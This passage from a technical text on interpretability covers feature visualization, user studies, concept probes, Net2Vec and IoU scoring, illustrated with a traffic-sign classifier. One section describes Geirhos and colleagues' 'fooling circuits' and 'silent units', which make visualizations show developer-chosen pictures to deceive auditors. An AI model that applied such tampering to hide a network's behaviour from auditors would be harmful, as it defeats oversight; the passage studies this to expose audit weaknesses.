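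| Activation | Natural images | Hard cut-off | Zhou and colleagues' formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 0% | 29% |
| 1 | 9% | 90% | 32% |
| 2 | 1% | 10% | 39% |
| Average | 0.11 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The cut-off mostly selects images that barely pass it. The formula selects strongly activating images about four times as often and departs less from natural images overall, with a KL divergence of 1.5 instead of 2.3, but 29% of its images do not activate the feature at all. Zhou and colleagues also prove that a tiny change in the threshold can abruptly change the cut-off's distribution, while the formula's distribution changes smoothly. In a two-dimensional simulation with an average activation of 6, a slight increase in the target moved the cut-off's distribution about twice as far as the formula's (0.032 against 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1).

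To produce pictures, they use the activation of a feature in the vision model DINOv3 to steer a diffusion model, a generator that turns noise into an image step by step. This makes it uncertain again which parts of a picture come from the generator. The formula also preserves confounds. The factor $e^{\beta s(x)}$ depends only on the activation, so among images with the same activation, $q$ contains the same mixture as $p$. If photographs with a 3 are usually blurred, then samples for a perfect detector of the 3 will usually be blurred too. Samples that are faithful to natural images keep such correlations, which optimisation from noise was supposed to remove.

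### How well people predict activations from the pictures

If a picture explains a unit, someone who has seen it should be able to predict how the unit responds to a new image. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, using channels of Inception-V1, an ImageNet classifier also called GoogLeNet. Participants saw nine reference images that activated a channel strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new photographs activated it strongly. The reference images were either photographs or synthetic pictures made with Olah and colleagues' method.

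The ten participants in the first experiment were right 82% of the time with synthetic pictures and 92% with photographs, where guessing gives 50%. They were also more confident with photographs and answered 3.7 seconds faster on average. A second experiment with 23 people confirmed the advantage of photographs and found no significant difference between experts and laypeople. Using channels that researchers had picked for their clear pictures did not help much either.

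The comparison may favour photographs, because the new images were photographs too. If a channel responds to dog eyes, the reference photographs and the correct answer will both also show noses and fur, so a participant who thinks the channel detects noses will still choose correctly. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mainly want to explain how networks respond to natural images. This is fair if the aim is to predict responses to similar photographs, but a check for shortcuts concerns photographs that lack the features that usually accompany the concept.

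Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, designed a task closer to this. They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a 90×90-pixel square covered in a different place. Participants had to say which copy activated the unit more. To do this well, they had to know which part of the photograph caused the activation. The researchers recruited 323 people online and used 50 for each type of reference image.

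| Task and reference images | Synthetic | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a photograph, 9 strong and 9 weak references (first experiment) | 82% | 92% |
| Choose a photograph, 9 strong and 9 weak references (second experiment) | 72% | 91% |
| Choose a photograph, 1 strong reference (second experiment) | 64% | 73% |
| Choose between covered copies, 9 strong references | 67% | 66–67% |

Without reference images, people chose the right covered copy 60% of the time, presumably because the important part of a photograph is often easy to guess. Synthetic pictures therefore added about seven percentage points, and photographs added about as much. If optimisation isolates causes in a way that people can use, synthetic pictures should have helped more than photographs in this task, but Zimmermann and colleagues found no sign that they did. However, the covered square was large and would often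 have hidden both an eye and the face around it, so the task could not test very fine distinctions.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) later found a flaw in the task of choosing between photographs. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, they replaced the strongly activating references with images from the middle of the activation range, which reveal almost nothing about the unit. Participants should have dropped to chance, 50%, but they scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, because they could rule out the photograph that resembled the weakly activating references. This makes scores for different networks hard to compare. It is less of a problem for comparing synthetic pictures with photographs, since participants could rule out images in both conditions.

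Colin and colleagues then compared six vision transformers, using about 13,400 responses from 377 participants. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that expresses a layer's activations as a combination of a few directions, rather than from single neurons. For each feature, participants saw nine photographs, heatmaps of where the feature was active, and a picture made with MACO. In one group of tasks, they clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph, and in another they described the feature in words.

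On the clicking task, where chance is 50, the ordinary classifier ViT-B scored 86. The four foundation models, trained on very broad data for many uses, scored between 71 (DINOv2) and 79.7 (CLIP). A model's accuracy did not predict its score, although six models are too few to rule out a connection. Because participants saw all three kinds of explanation together, we cannot tell from the study what the synthetic picture contributed. Participants were most confident in their descriptions of DINOv2's features, although they clicked least accurately on that model. So an engineer's confidence that a picture shows a 3 does not measure how well the picture explains the channel.

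### Pictures that a developer can choose

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) raise a more basic objection in *Don't trust your eyes*. They built networks in which the picture generated for a unit is unrelated to how that unit responds to photographs.

Their first construction, a "fooling circuit", has six units. Suppose that unit F responds to feathers and unit D to donuts. The goal is a unit A that responds to feathers in photographs but produces a picture of a donut. Unit E is a small classifier that outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic picture. That is an easy distinction because activation maximization starts from noise, and the images along the way never look like photographs. The remaining units use a function that replaces negative values with 0, written $\max(0,\cdot)$, and a constant $k$ larger than any activation:

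$$B=\max(0,\;D-kE),\qquad C=\max(0,\;F-k(1-E)),\qquad A=B+C$$

For a photograph, $E=1$. The large constant reduces B to 0 and leaves C equal to F, so A responds to feathers. For a synthetic picture, $E=0$, which sets C to 0 and leaves B equal to D. The gradient then flows only through the donut unit, and the program draws a donut.

Geirhos and colleagues added such a circuit to every unit in the last layer of Inception-V1, which gave each class the picture of another class. Accuracy on ImageNet fell only slightly, from 69.146% to 68.744%. The loss came from errors by E, which was right 99.49% of the time. With a slight modification, the circuit can produce any picture the developer chooses, and the researchers used the Mona Lisa.

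The second construction needs no classifier. It relies on synthetic pictures usually activating a unit far more strongly than any photograph does. Geirhos and colleagues added "silent units" to a layer of ResNet-50, with a negative constant so large that photographs never activate them. When activation maximization pushes the activation beyond the range that photographs produce, the silent units activate and dominate the gradient. All 512 units in the layer then had nearly identical pictures, while the network's accuracy did not change.

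A traffic-sign classifier could hide a shortcut in the same way. F would be a unit that detects the telltale patch at the edge of the image, and D would be a unit that responds to a neatly drawn 3. The visualization would show the digit, but the classifier would still rely on the patch when given photographs.

This matters most to outside auditors such as regulators, who did not train the network and have to work with what the developer gives them. A developer who wants to pass the audit has a reason to tamper with the network, and ordinary accuracy tests will not reveal the tampering. If the developer knows which method the auditor will use, they can prepare the network for it. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualization is not a reliable tool for such audits, though they do not know whether this kind of deception will become realistic.

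An auditor with full access could search for units that serve no apparent purpose, vary the method and the starting image, and compare the pictures with dataset examples. These steps would make deception harder but not impossible, since developers can manipulate dataset examples too, as Geirhos and colleagues point out. The people who trained the network know that nobody has tampered with it, but anyone else needs evidence of this before using a picture in a safety case.

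### A check on ordinary networks

Most networks contain no fooling circuit, so Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unmodified Inception-V1. They reasoned that if a picture for the class "cat" explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units throughout the network as photographs of cats do.

They compared activations layer by layer, using a rank correlation, which is high when two images activate the same units most and the same units least. They then rescaled the results so that 1 means a picture resembles photographs of its class as much as those photographs resemble each other, and 0 means it resembles them no more than photographs of other classes do. The pictures scored close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers, where a picture of a cat resembled a photograph of a cat about as much as a photograph of a pizza did. Similarity rose only in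 the last third.

Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualization does not explain how networks process natural images. They accept that a visualization may differ from photographs in its simplest features, such as edges and colours. But the middle layers supposedly respond to parts of objects, so a good visualization of a cat should resemble a photograph of one in those layers.

The result is strong evidence against treating a class picture as a typical input, but weaker evidence that the picture shows the wrong features. The correlation covers all units in a layer, including those that respond to carpets and sofas, which a picture of only the relevant features would not activate. Even so, if ears and whiskers activated the same units in the class picture and in typical inputs, one would expect a correlation clearly above 0. The check also covers only class pictures made with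 one method, not pictures of individual channels in the middle of the network.

The check would need a different baseline for speed limits. Photographs of "30" and "80" signs share the ring, the disc and the 0, so they would activate many of the same units, and the scale from 0 to 1 would cover a very small difference. Comparing "30" signs with warning signs would give a clearer scale but would not test for the digit.

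VITAL offers a partial answer. Görgün and colleagues compared pictures of five dog breeds with photographs in the network's second-to-last layer. Pictures made with the frequency-space method all landed at one point, far from any photograph, while VITAL's landed in the middle of the photographs of the correct breed. But Geirhos and colleagues had already found higher similarity in that part of the network. VITAL also adjusts its pictures to match the activations of photographs, which guarantees some agreement. A method would be a better answer if it matched activations in a few layers and its pictures also agreed with photographs in the layers between them. Even that would not be enough to trust a picture, because Geirhos and colleagues present their check as necessary but not sufficient.

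### What a maximum leaves open

The last objection is mathematical. Suppose visualization works perfectly and finds the images that activate a unit $f$ most and least, along with both activation values. How well can we then predict $f(x)$ for another image $x$?

The trivial strategy of always guessing the midpoint between the maximum and minimum activations is never wrong by more than half the range. Geirhos and colleagues prove that no strategy can guarantee a smaller error if all we know is that $f$ belongs to a neural network. For every unit and every prediction method, there is another possible unit with exactly the same extreme images and values for which the method is wrong by at least half the range on some image. No method can even guarantee a correct answer about whether an activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

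Two simple units show why. Let $d$ be 1 if an image contains the digit 3 and 0 if it does not, and define $c$ the same way for a companion feature, such as a patch at the edge. Values in between are allowed.

| | $f_1=0.9d+0.1c$ | $f_2=0.1d+0.9c$ |
|---|---|---|
| Digit and companion | 1 | 1 |
| Digit only | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Companion only | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

Both units reach their maximum when the digit and the companion are present, so their pictures are identical. But $f_1$ detects the digit well, while $f_2$ mostly detects the companion. The same problem arises with the dumbbell and the arm. Geirhos and colleagues find that the guarantee fails even for such weighted sums when there is more than one input. It holds for a weighted sum of a single input and for constants, which don't need to be visualised.

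The theorem rules out a guarantee, but pictures may still be useful for the networks people train, and participants in the user studies predicted activations better than chance. Several pictures, or photographs at different levels of activation, also contain more information than two extremes. In the example, one photograph with the digit and no companion is enough to tell $f_1$ from $f_2$. But someone has to find or make that photograph, and the picture can only suggest which one to look for.

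### From a picture to a test

Geirhos and colleagues still recommend visualization for exploring a network, but they advise against using it to confirm a claim. They suggest always combining it with other methods, including dataset examples. *Feature Visualization* had already said that visualization alone would never give a completely satisfactory understanding.

To explore the traffic-sign classifier, an engineer might generate several pictures for each channel in the last convolutional layer and find a channel whose pictures show two curves that could belong to a 3 or an 8. The engineer then measures that channel's activation on "30" and "80" signs, and on copies of both with the left side of the first digit covered. If the channel responds equally to both numbers, it does not detect the 3. The pictures spare the engineer from testing all 250 channels for many possible shapes, but the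 engineer still needs the measurements to check what the channel detects.

If no picture shows a 3, the classifier may still have learned the digit. The smoothness penalty may have suppressed thin strokes, the program may have drawn only one of several patterns that activate the channel, or many channels may represent the digit together. In the last case, pictures of single channels will not reveal it, so the engineer has to use labelled images of the digit to search for a direction in activation space.

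## Concept embeddings and how they are found

When no single channel detects the digit 3, an engineer can use a probe to look for a combination of channels that does. The probe gives each channel a weight, and these weights form a vector in activation space called the concept embedding of the digit 3.

Two channels are enough to show the idea. Channel A responds to two curves that are open to the left, which occur in a 3 and in an 8. Channel B responds to a closed left side, which occurs in an 8 and in a 6. The probe computes $2A-2B-1$ and answers "3" if the result is positive:

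| Digit | A | B | $2A-2B-1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

Neither channel separates the 3 from all the other digits, but the combination does. Its concept embedding is the vector $(2,-2)$.

### Training a probe

The procedure has six steps, and the network's own weights stay fixed throughout:

1. Choose a layer.
2. Collect images that contain a 3 and images that do not, and set some of both aside for testing.
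3. Run every image $x$ through the network and record the layer's activations as a vector $h(x)$.
4. Fit a linear classifier that predicts the label from $h(x)$.
5. Take the classifier's weights $w$ as the concept embedding.
6. Measure how well the classifier predicts the labels of the images set aside.

A common choice for step 4 is logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability:

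$$p(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h(x)+b)}}$$

In the example above, the sum of 1 for the digit 3 gives a probability of 0.73, and the sum of −1 for the digit 8 gives 0.27. Training adjusts $w$ and the constant $b$ to minimise the cross-entropy over $N$ images, where the label $y_n$ is 1 if image $n$ contains a 3 and 0 otherwise:

$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big[y_n\log p(x_n)+(1-y_n)\log(1-p(x_n))\big]$$

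This loss is largest for confident mistakes. If an image contains a 3, a predicted probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6.

The points where $w\cdot h+b=0$ form a hyperplane, a flat boundary that divides activation space into a side for "3" and a side for "not 3". The vector $w$, called the normal vector, is perpendicular to this boundary. Moving a point in the direction of $w$ raises the probe's output faster than moving it in any other direction, so the probe's weights can serve as a direction for the concept.

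The meaning of a good result depends on several choices, starting with the layer. In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) trained probes on AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, and found that results generally improved with depth, except for colours. For a traffic-sign classifier, the engineer might therefore look for a red border in an early layer and for a digit in a later one, where a position covers enough pixels to contain the digit.

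The counterexamples matter as much as the examples. If the counterexamples to "30" signs are mostly blue arrow signs, a probe can identify the "30" signs by their red ring, so many counterexamples should be other speed limit signs. The proportion of counterexamples also matters, because when 5% of the images contain a 3, a probe that always outputs "no" is 95% accurate. Fong and Vedaldi avoid this by sampling examples and counterexamples with equal probability in training and by testing on a balanced set, where such a probe is 50% accurate.

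In a convolutional layer, the engineer also has to decide how to define $h(x)$. The last convolutional layer of the IDSIA network has 250 channels on a 6×6 grid, so a probe on the whole layer needs 9,000 weights. Averaging each channel over the grid reduces this to 250, but it weakens the signal from small objects. A channel with the value 1 at two of the 36 positions and 0 elsewhere has an average of only 0.06. The engineer can also apply a probe to one position at a time, which also needs 250 weights and shows where the concept is.

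The test in step 6 is essential because a linear probe with 9,000 weights can almost always fit the labels of 1,000 training images perfectly, even if the labels are random. In GTSRB, the test images should also show different physical signs from the training images, or the probe might recognise a sign by its dirt or surroundings.

### Scoring a predicted region

If the labels are masks, the probe can predict for each position whether it belongs to the concept. The program then enlarges the grid of predictions to the size of the mask and compares the two. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the predicted region $P$ and the true region $T$, divided by the area covered by either:

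$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{|P\cap T|}{|P\cup T|}$$

Suppose a digit covers 20 pixels, the probe predicts a region of 25 pixels, and 15 pixels lie in both. Together the regions cover 20 + 25 − 15 = 30 pixels, so the IoU is 15/30 = 0.5.

The share of correctly labelled pixels would be much less informative. In a 48×48 image, this prediction gets 15 of 2,304 pixels wrong and scores 99.3%. A probe that predicts no digit anywhere gets 20 pixels wrong and scores 99.1%, but its IoU is 0.

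For a whole dataset, researchers usually report the set IoU, which is the sum of all the intersections divided by the sum of all the unions. Large regions therefore count more. If the probe completely misses a distant sign in another image, where the two regions together cover 6 pixels, the set IoU falls from 0.5 to 15/36, or 0.42, while the average of the two images' IoU values would be 0.25. This weighting matters for GTSRB, where the same sign appears at very different sizes.

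### From single channels to combinations

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou et al., 2017) used IoU to match single channels with concepts, without training anything. It introduced Broden, a dataset with labels for 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, parts, objects and scenes. For each channel, it set a threshold that the channel's activations exceed at only 0.5% of all positions in the dataset. It treated the regions above the threshold as the channel's prediction and compared them with the mask of every concept. It counted the channel as a detector for the best-matching concept if their IoU was above 0.04.

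That threshold for calling a channel a "detector" is lenient. If the true region has 20 pixels and the predicted one has 25, an overlap of two pixels is enough. But the method makes high scores impossible for common concepts. A channel's regions cover only 0.5% of the dataset, so for a concept that covers 5% of it, the IoU cannot exceed 0.1 even if every predicted pixel is correct. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not how the networks ranked.

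Earlier research had suggested that random mixtures of channels are just as easy to interpret as single channels. Bau and colleagues got their most important result by testing this on the 256 channels in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to classify scenes. They rotated the activation space at random, so that every new coordinate was a mixture of all channels. The rotation loses no information, because a later layer could undo it and produce the same outputs. Yet the number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%. The channels of this network therefore match human concepts far more often than random mixtures of them do.

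Human raters accepted 71% of the method's labels in the last convolutional layer as descriptions of what activated a channel, compared with 91% of labels that people had written. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. The method can only assign labels from its dataset, Broden, which has few suitable terms for the simple patterns found in early layers.

Fong and Vedaldi doubted that one channel per concept could be the whole story, since a network usually has far fewer channels than there are concepts it may need. They kept the thresholds $T_k$ from Network Dissection but gave every channel a weight. A position with activations $A_k$ belongs to the concept if

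$$\sum_k w_k\,\mathbb{1}[A_k>T_k]>0$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Network Dissection is the special case in which one weight is 1 and all others are 0, which makes the two methods directly comparable.

On images not used in training, combinations of channels did better on average than the best single channel, even in the first layer. For some colours, they did up to four times as well. The best number of channels for predicting regions from AlexNet's last convolutional layer was about 8 for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. For parts and materials, adding more channels made the results worse.

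This is compatible with the rotation experiment. Single channels match concepts better than random directions do, but the best direction for a concept usually combines several channels.

Fong and Vedaldi computed the IoU of regions only over images that contain the concept, so false positives in other images did not affect the score. For example, a probe for the digit 3 that also responds to every 8 would not score lower on "30" signs, because they contain no 8. Tests of the method on digits should therefore include signs without the digit.

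In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) trained a linear classifier on a layer's activations for whole images, without using masks. They called the classifier's normal vector a concept activation vector. The main practical advantage is that users can define a concept after the network has been trained, using only a set of example images. Kim and colleagues report evidence that the vectors corresponded to the intended concepts, and they applied them to ordinary image classifiers and a medical one. The TCAV score uses these vectors to measure whether moving along the embedding would raise a class output. But Schwalbe notes that locating a concept in an image is hard when the labels only describe the image as a whole.

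On the last convolutional layer of the IDSIA network, the methods would compare as follows:

| Method | Labels | What the concept model takes in | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | masks | one channel at one position | none, the program picks a channel |
| Net2Vec for regions | masks | all channels at one position | 250 |
| Net2Vec for whole images | yes or no | all channels, averaged over the grid | 250 and a constant |
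| Concept activation vector | yes or no | all channels at all positions | 9,000 and a constant |

### Finding digits in a traffic-sign classifier

Schwalbe and Schels (2020), in *Concept Enforcement and Modularization as Methods for the ISO 26262 Safety Argumentation*, tried the Net2Vec approach on traffic signs as part of a proposal for arguing that neural networks are safe. They trained a classifier on images from 15 GTSRB classes, scaled to 48×48 pixels. It had four blocks of 3×3 convolution and 2×2 pooling, followed by three fully connected layers, and reached 98.2% accuracy. The concepts were the digits on speed limit signs, which made up five of the 15 classes. For each digit, they combined all images containing it with a random sample of other images in a ratio of 7 to 3.

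Net2Vec examines one position at a time, which did not work well here. In the third convolutional layer, where Schwalbe and Schels looked for the digits, each position depends on 18×18 pixels because of the filter and pooling sizes. This area may cover only part of a digit, which may not be enough to identify it, since a 3 and a 5 have the same lower half. Schwalbe and Schels therefore gave the probe a window three positions wide and four high, which depends on 26×30 pixels. The probe has one weight for each channel at each of the 12 positions, and these weights form the concept embedding. The window slides across the layer, and at each place the probe predicts whether the window is centred on the digit.

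The researchers then varied how they trained the probe. One loss was the cross-entropy, and another was the mean squared error between prediction and label. They also adapted a loss from Net2Vec's source code that rewards overlap, both inside and outside the digit. Finally, they used IoU itself as the training objective. Ordinary IoU has no useful gradient because a pixel is either in the region or not, so they let the prediction $M$ take any value between 0 and 1 and compared it with the true mask $T$:

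$$\mathrm{IoU}_{\text{smooth}}=\frac{\sum TM+1}{\sum (T+M-TM)+1}$$

The sums run over all pixels of all images. The added 1 keeps the fraction defined when both regions are empty.

They trained each probe in two ways, from scratch and after pretraining. In pretraining, the probe first learned to sort single windows with and without the digit, in equal numbers, which it did with an average accuracy of 91%. These are the mean set IoU values for the digit 3 over ten runs:

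| Training loss | With pretraining | Without pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.473 | 0.094 |
| Mean squared error | 0.423 | 0.025 |
| Overlap loss from Net2Vec's code | 0.313 | 0.016 |
| The same loss with two modifications | 0.386 | 0.200 |
| IoU loss | 0.264 | 0.325 |

One modification gave extra weight to the rare pixels that belong to the digit. The other used a graded target, which gives partial credit to a window that contains part of the digit. They improved only the overlap loss, and the extra weight made training with cross-entropy numerically unstable.

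The best IoU, 0.473, is not directly comparable with an accuracy of 91%, because IoU also depends on where the probe places the digit. A probe could recognise every 3 and still score below 0.5 if it placed them slightly off. Two pooling layers precede the third convolutional layer, so its neighbouring positions are four pixels apart. If a digit is ten pixels wide and the probe places it one position too far to the side, the predicted and true regions share six columns of pixels and together cover 14, which gives an IoU of 0.43.

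The labels may also have lowered the score. The signs are so uniform that Schwalbe and Schels labelled the digits at fixed places instead of marking them in each photograph. "30" is the only class with a 3, so a high score would not prove that the probe had found the digit rather than the class.

Schwalbe and Schels could set more than half of the weights to zero without making the predictions worse, and sometimes the predictions improved. This agrees with the finding, from a different network and task, that a limited number of channels is often enough. In *Concept Embedding Analysis Based Methods for the Safety Assurance of Deep Neural Networks*, Schwalbe (2022) later adapted the method to networks that locate objects in high-resolution images, with parts such as eyes as concepts.

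### When a low score is the probe's fault

Every row of the table uses the same traffic-sign classifier, layer and images. Only the training of the probe differs, and with cross-entropy this moved the score from 0.094 to 0.473. The variance between runs was below 0.004, a standard deviation of at most about 0.06, so chance doesn't explain the gap. An engineer who had tried only cross-entropy without pretraining might have wrongly concluded that the network does not represent the 3.

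Schwalbe and Schels suspect that cross-entropy and squared error start badly because they hardly take distance into account. They penalize a prediction one position away from the digit as much as one in the opposite corner. The runs without pretraining may also have ended too early, which would be a simpler explanation. For a linear probe, cross-entropy has no false minima in which training could get stuck, so training for long enough should give much the same result from any starting point, yet pretraining helped a lot.

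Processing after training also affects the scores. Before scoring, the researchers enlarged each predicted point to roughly the size of a digit. Without this step, the probes trained with the IoU loss scored 0.093 instead of 0.325, because they marked only a few points well inside the digit.

The problem also occurs in larger networks. In *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions*, Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade (2023) trained concept vectors for six of them with Net2Vec's loss, which can have false minima. In one layer of the object detector DETR, the mean IoU was 0.68 when all weights started at 0 and 0.02 when they started at 1. Of the attempts that started at 1, 97% failed completely.

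A high score on new images therefore shows that the layer contains information that predicts the label, though not what that information is. A low score shows only that this probe, trained this way, did not find any. Before reporting that a concept is missing, an engineer should try several losses, starting points, window sizes and layers. Trying more variants makes it more likely that one scores well by luck, so the engineer should choose the best variant on one set of images and report its score on another.

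### When one direction is not enough

A probe can also fail because the concept does not lie in one direction. Suppose distant 3s lie at −1 along some axis in activation space, close 3s at +1, and all other digits around 0. No threshold on this axis separates the 3s from the rest. If the other axes don't help, every linear probe fails, even though the network represents both kinds of 3 clearly.

Mikriukov and colleagues looked for such cases with local concept embeddings. They trained a separate vector for each image instead of one vector on all images, so each vector only had to separate the concept from the background in its own image. They then grouped similar vectors into clusters. Training on small samples of images would have worked less well, because averaging across images obscures rare variants. If 10 of 100 images show a variant, the chance that a random sample of 10 consists of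 exactly those images is about 6 in 100 trillion.

The researchers used 3,212 labelled regions of people, vehicles and animals from MS COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. The vectors for "car" formed separate clusters for near, middle-distance and distant cars in the two networks trained to locate objects. In the four image classifiers, they found only the near and middle-distance clusters. They suggest this is because the classifiers had learned from photographs that mostly show a single large object.

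The vectors for cars, trucks and buses also overlapped. Some of the overlap arose because annotators had marked the same region as a car in one mask and a truck in another, and the rest because the word "truck" covers vans, pickups and semi-trailers. A better probe would not help in such cases, so the engineer has to correct the labels or split the concept, as Heidemann and colleagues did with the triangles.

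To find out how much a single vector misses, Mikriukov and colleagues compared several methods on the same photographs. The results for a deep layer of YOLOv5, another network that locates objects, were typical in some respects:

| Concept representation | Mean IoU |
|---|---|
| Best single channel (Network Dissection) | 0.25 |
| Net2Vec with 16 channels | 0.37 |
| Net2Vec with all channels | 0.50 |
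| Average of all local vectors | 0.36 |
| Average of each cluster, best match for the image | 0.58 |
| Local vector for each image | 0.63 |

The comparison between single channels and Net2Vec is the most solid. Net2Vec scored higher (0.33 to 0.59) than single channels (0.15 to 0.25) in all 17 layers tested. Fong and Vedaldi's result thus holds for much newer networks, including vision transformers.

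The advantage of local vectors is harder to judge. Each was scored on the same image it was trained on, so the 0.63 is an upper limit rather than a prediction for new images. The cluster averages also had an advantage, because the comparison used whichever cluster fitted the image best, and choosing it requires the true mask. Even so, Net2Vec's single vector did better than the cluster averages in four of the 17 layers. In the last layer of the vision transformer ViT, it scored 0.52 and the clusters scored 0.43. A single direction is therefore often a reasonable summary, even where the vectors form clusters.

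A cluster may also reflect the background rather than a variant of the concept. A local vector that separates a cat from the sofa it is sitting on depends on the sofa as well as the cat. For "person", Mikriukov and colleagues found clusters for tennis, baseball, skiing and surfing, which could reflect snow and waves as much as people. They propose pasting each object onto many different backgrounds to remove this effect, but leave that to future research.

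For the traffic-sign classifier, local vectors may be most useful for finding odd images. Mikriukov and colleagues looked at the vectors furthest from all others of the same concept and found faulty masks, blurred animals and a "person" with only a hand visible. The overexposed priority-road signs might also stand out among the vectors for "yellow". An easier way to test for clusters is to compare a probe's scores on distant and close signs. If it scores much worse on one group, the engineer can train a separate probe for that group and see whether the score improves.

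Concepts can also be spread over several layers, in which case a probe on a single layer captures only part of the information. Schwalbe and Schels define a concept embedding broadly enough to include neurons from different layers, but their experiment used one layer. Mikriukov and colleagues suggest joining the activations of several layers into one long vector before training, but have not yet tested this.

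Mikriukov and colleagues mention an alternative to the flat boundary, a method by Crabbé and van der Schaar that represents a concept as a region of activation space, which can include several clusters. It would not resolve the overlap between cars and trucks, because no boundary can separate two concepts that occupy the same place. A flexible probe's success is also harder to interpret. If the probe can combine activations in complicated ways, it may itself learn to recognise a 3 from edges and curves in a layer where the network has not yet combined them.

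## Whether the direction found stands for the intended concept

When a linear probe predicts "triangular" accurately on new images, researchers usually infer that the layer represents the concept. *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (2023) explicitly treats a probe that effectively separates examples of a concept from unrelated ones as evidence that the model has learned the concept. Accuracy is sometimes the only filter. *Extracting Interpretable Concept-Based Decision Trees from CNNs* (2019) trained probes on ResNet-50, discarded those with validation accuracy below 75% and used the rest.

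A probe's success doesn't show that the direction it found stands for the intended concept if the probe has learned a confound, or if it would have done just as well on an untrained network. The conclusion is also doubtful if a different sample of images would have produced a different direction.

### Probes trained without the concept

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, tested how accurate a probe can be when none of its training images contain the concept. They used ResNet-50 and 148 kinds of object from the Broden dataset. For "horse", the procedure was as follows:

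1. Train an ordinary probe on 50 images with a horse and 50 without.
2. Run it on further images without a horse, and collect 50 that it wrongly labels "horse".
3. Train a second probe to tell these false positives from other images without a horse.
4. Test both probes on the same 200 new images, half of which contain a horse.

Averaged over all concepts, the ordinary probes were right 81% of the time and the deliberately misaligned ones 74%. Guessing gives 50%, so the misaligned probes had about three quarters of the ordinary probes' advantage over guessing.

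The researchers also compared the vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The ordinary and misaligned vectors for a concept had an average similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 for the vectors for "sink" and "toilet", two objects that often appear in the same rooms. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of an ordinary probe's accuracy comes from features that merely accompany the concept.

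The 74% accuracy shows that accuracy alone cannot establish what a probe has learned. The similarity of 0.62 is weaker evidence, because the examples for the misaligned probe were selected using the ordinary probe. A probe trained on images that another probe labelled "horse" will end up with a partly similar direction, whatever that direction stands for. The false positives may also include cows, which have legs and fur like horses, and not just empty pastures.

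A more direct test replaces the background. The researchers cut the objects out of the test images and put random images without the concept behind them. These are the average accuracies over five runs:

| Probe | Original background | Random background |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary probe | 0.829 | 0.551 |
| Ordinary probe, channels pooled over the grid | 0.848 | 0.571 |
| Difference of means | 0.804 | 0.535 |
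| Probe trained with masks | 0.633 | 0.590 |
| Probe trained with masks, channels pooled | 0.728 | 0.607 |

The difference of means, also called Pattern-CAV, subtracts the average activation of the counterexamples from that of the examples. It does badly on random backgrounds because a feature in 99 of 100 examples keeps almost its full weight in the average.

Some of the 28-point drop may come from the editing, since a pasted horse has unnatural edges and lighting. Pasting horses onto other pastures would measure the effect of editing alone. The mask-trained probes were tested on the same edited images and dropped only 4 points, or 12 with pooling, although their scores were lower to begin with. Editing is therefore unlikely to explain the whole drop.

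The ordinary probes also had some use. Moving activations along the vector for "dog" raised the outputs for dog breeds about 70% of the time, compared with about 50% for most other classes. The vectors seem to combine the concept with its surroundings, and accuracy on ordinary photographs does not show how much of each they contain.

### Looking at what the probe has found

Replacing the background only tests a confound that someone has already suspected. A picture of the probe's direction can suggest others. To make such pictures, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues searched for the image $x$ that maximises

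$$\frac{f(x)\cdot v}{\|f(x)\|}$$

where $f(x)$ is the layer's activation and $v$ the concept embedding. Dividing by the length of $f(x)$ prevents the program from succeeding just by making all activations larger. The pictures for "boat" contained water, those for "car" contained roads, and those for "horse" contained grass or hay. Pictures for mask-trained probes had less of this background.

The researchers then removed from the "car" vector the component that it shared with its misaligned counterpart $u$:

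$$v_{\text{new}}=v-(u\cdot v)\,u$$

Vegetation and road became much less prominent in the picture, which supports the claim that the ordinary probe had learned them. But the subtraction removes everything the two vectors share, which may include features of the car.

The probe and the picture compensate for each other's weaknesses. A viewer has to guess what a picture of an unknown channel shows, but a picture of the vector for "car" comes with an intended meaning, so the viewer only has to look for what does not belong. Picturing the probe's vector also means that someone examines it. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues observe that researchers scrutinise vectors found without labels, because they have to work out what those vectors mean, but rarely question a vector that already has a name. Someone still has to recognise the confound in the picture, as with the dumbbell's arm.

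Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also propose a spatial attribution map, which shows where in an image the probe finds its evidence. A linear probe's output is a sum, so it splits exactly into one contribution for each position of an $H\times W$ grid:

$$v\cdot z+b=\sum_{h,w}\Big(\frac{b}{HW}+\sum_c v_{c,h,w}\,z_{c,h,w}\Big)$$

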